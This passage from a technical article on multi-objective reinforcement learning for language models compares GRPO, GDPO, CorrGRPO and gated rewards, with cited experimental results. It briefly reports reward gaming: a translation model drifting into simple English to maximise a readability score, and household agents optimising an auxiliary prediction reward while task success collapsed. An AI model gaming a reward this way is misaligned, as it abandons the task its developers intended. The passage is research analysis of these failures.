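The average of this estimate is correct when the responses come from the current policy, but its gradient matches that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Training therefore does not settle on a tilted policy. It settles where

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − Ā(y)/β),

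with Ā(y) for the expected advantage of response y. Apart from the normalised reward, this has the same form as the optimum for the reversed divergence given earlier.

When a question has two possible answers and the group is large, the size of the reward gap has no effect. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the formula gives the better answer a probability of 99.8%, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 0.01. The tilted policy would give it more than 99.99% in the first case and 52% in the second. With groups of two, GRPO uses only which response scored higher, much as Nash learning does. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the gradient of the KL term and not dividing by the standard deviation together restore the usual RLHF objective, up to a factor that depends on group size.

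### Arguments for and against dividing

For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so a small improvement counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. For a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the division raises the contribution of very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7% of the gradient.

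*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the size of each update to the prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the choice of normalisation made little difference in runs with a model of about a billion parameters. Those runs ended after 80 training steps, while every variant was still improving.

Bay and Yearick also show that a group teaches the model nothing if every response is right or every response is wrong. On the same dataset this would happen to 44% of groups of eight. But a second reward can take over these groups. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to complete tasks in a simulated household, with an additional reward for predicting what they would observe next. Let λ be the coefficient on this reward and s_j the prediction score of attempt j. If every attempt fails and the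 prediction scores are the main source of variation, then

A_j ≈ λ(s_j − s̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_j − s̄) / σ_s.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient, so making it smaller does not help. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less, although the agents had learned to predict their observations almost perfectly. Removing only the division brought performance back to that of agents trained without the additional reward. GDPO would preserve the coefficient, because its weights multiply the rewards after normalisation.

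Summing the rewards before normalising also lets the reward with the largest spread dominate. Ichihara and colleagues show that for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward k and GRPO's advantage is σ_k/σ, where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k and σ is that of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

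They trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separately normalised rewards. Lowering the weight on readability might also have helped, but developers would have needed to know by how much. Separate normalisation shares a drawback with KL budgets, which is that a reward gets full influence even when the differences in its scores are mostly noise.

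### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, followed by the share of answers over that limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
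| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Both GDPO and GRPO made answers shorter but less accurate, though GDPO lost less accuracy. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four, so the claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but not for accuracy.

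The derived weights may explain why length improved so reliably. In a group of 16 responses with eight correct answers and one overlong answer, the length reward has about half the standard deviation of the correctness reward. GRPO weights the two rewards equally, while GDPO gives length about twice the weight of correctness and penalises each violation more as violations become rarer.

In a second task, models had to call software tools correctly and in the required format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A version of GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format had little influence on the sum. Division probably helped in groups where correctness hardly varied,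 by amplifying the remaining differences in format, although the same amplification ruined Wang's agents.

When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. In the *SAW* (2026) experiments, by contrast, correctness levelled off early while format was still changing. The paper's method adjusts the reward weights during training.

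### Normalising by correlation or by gradient

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted sum and change only what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a large scale can dominate it. They replace each covariance with the correlation ρ_kl:

A_j = (r_j − group mean) / √(Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl).

By the same derivation as before, the weights are α_k for every prompt, and the effective KL strength is β√(Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl). With two rewards, this is 2β if they rise and fall together, 1.41β if they are uncorrelated, and almost zero if they are exactly opposed. The last case is a problem when the weights are unequal, because the rewards do not cancel in the numerator, and dividing by a number close to zero makes the advantages enormous.

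Hu and colleagues trained four coding models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a sum of seven rewards. Their method solved the most problems on average at every size. At 7 billion parameters it solved 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO, 47.3% for GRPO and 47.6% before training. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so GDPO's advantage did not carry over to these tasks.

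Within each group, CorrGRPO's advantages are proportional to GRPO's, so all the improvement must come from the weight given to each group and the overall size of the updates. With seven uncorrelated rewards, CorrGRPO divides by 2.6, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is at most about 0.75 when the total runs from 0 to 1.5. Some of the gain could therefore come from smaller updates or from a KL penalty that is stronger relative to the reward.

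Another option is to normalise gradients. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compute a separate gradient for each objective and divide it by a power of its length. Dividing by the length itself removes the effect of each reward's unit, while still applying the same weights to every prompt in a batch. On one safety dataset, a Mistral-7B model trained this way scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. To save memory, the method uses only the gradients of the model's last layer.

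### The covariance rule

An objective can fall during training even though its weight is positive. To see why, suppose that an update tilts the current policy π towards a combined score s, with a step size η in place of 1/β. By the covariance formula given earlier for tilted policies, the expected value of reward r_m changes by Cov_π(r_m, exp(ηs)/Z). For small η, exp(ηs)/Z is approximately 1 + η(s − E_π[s]), so the change is approximately

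η Cov_π(r_m, s).

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive this rule and average it over prompts. For a weighted sum, the covariance is

α_m Var(r_m) + Σ_{k≠m} α_k Cov(r_m, r_k).

The first term is never negative, but the others can outweigh it. In the three-response example, when the policy gives each response probability 1/3, each reward has a variance of 0.169, and their covariance is −0.164. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second reward's covariance with the weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.169 − 0.6 × 0.164 = −0.031, so the second reward falls even though it has 40% of the weight.

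A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy changes the score to s − β ln(π/π_ref). At the tilted policy, this score is the same for every response, so all the covariances are zero and the policy stops changing.

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives, along with their own method. On mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, they found interference in 19 of 30 runs, meaning that one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Accuracy was always the objective that fell, and 18 of the 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. Interference also appeared on other tasks. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests dropped from 0.565 to 0.424 as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

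One Qwen2.5 model reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, but only 0.359 when trained on all three objectives with equal weights. The drop in accuracy therefore comes mostly from combining the objectives, not from unstable training.

The covariance rule only partly predicts these declines. In a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts, and it fell by 0.04 while compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19. But its average covariance was slightly positive, so the rule would predict a tiny gain. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang explain that the rule describes a single small update, not the result of a long run.

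COVER raises an objective's weight whenever that objective's covariance with the advantage is below a target. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the weight never comes back down. With a high target for accuracy on the mathematics problems, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At this setting the covariance never reached its target, so the method raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total weight. A schedule that increased the weight over time might have done about as well.

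### Gated and multiplied rewards

Since adjusting weights had little effect, Liu and colleagues also tried a gated reward, in which an answer earns the reward for brevity only if it is correct. An ordinary sum gives a short wrong answer a score of 1, the same as a long correct one. The gate lowers the short wrong answer's score to 0 and leaves the long correct answer at 1 and the short correct answer at 2. On AIME, the gate raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on the gated reward also changed the model's behaviour more predictably.

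Gating aggregates rewards per response, so the optimum is the tilted policy for the gated reward. The table shows this policy for the three-response example at β = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy. The first reward is helpfulness, the second is harmlessness, and the gate requires a harmlessness of at least 0.3.

| Combined reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness + harmlessness | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
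| Harmlessness + gated helpfulness | 0.00004 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Gated helpfulness alone | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.965 |
| Helpfulness × harmlessness | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.712 |

Both gated versions nearly eliminate the dangerous answer A. The policy mostly refuses (B) if harmlessness also earns its own reward, and mostly gives the cautious partial answer (C) if harmlessness is only a gate. A minimum for average harmlessness would still allow some dangerous answers.

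A gated reward gives the model no reason to make partial progress, because a response just below the threshold earns no more than one far below it. Multiplying the rewards avoids the sudden jump at the threshold, but the product depends on where each reward's zero is set, and two negative rewards multiply to a positive one.

Other developers use gates for different purposes. In CorrGRPO's coding tasks, a program earns a reward for speed only if it passes every test. Ye and colleagues, at Apple, reward a caption's language only if its length falls within a set range relative to a reference caption. They chose this over a penalty proportional to length because such a penalty can push the model towards the reference length too early in training.

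### What developers report about mixing rewards and the KL term

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as a safe alternative to what the user asked for. OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained in this way, with its earlier model o3, which it had trained to refuse. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, that its failures were less severe and that its answers were substantially more helpful. Judging the output instead of the request allows partial answers like C, which a strict choice between complying and refusing excludes.

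Developers normalise rewards differently. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as does a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO. Apple's captioning method follows GDPO in normalising each reward separately.

They also differ on the KL term. Apple's stated objective has none, and the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also left it out. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps it when training models for both accuracy and speed. In early 2025, the default β for GRPO in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, was 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun, writing at the time, suggest that with β this low, the result may mostly reflect the rewards and not the reference policy.

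Without the KL term, the tilted policy is no longer the optimum of the training objective. On each prompt, an unrestricted policy moves towards the response with the highest combined reward, and how far it moves depends on the learning rate, clipping and when training stops. Normalising each reward separately can change which response scores highest, whereas dividing the total by its standard deviation does not.
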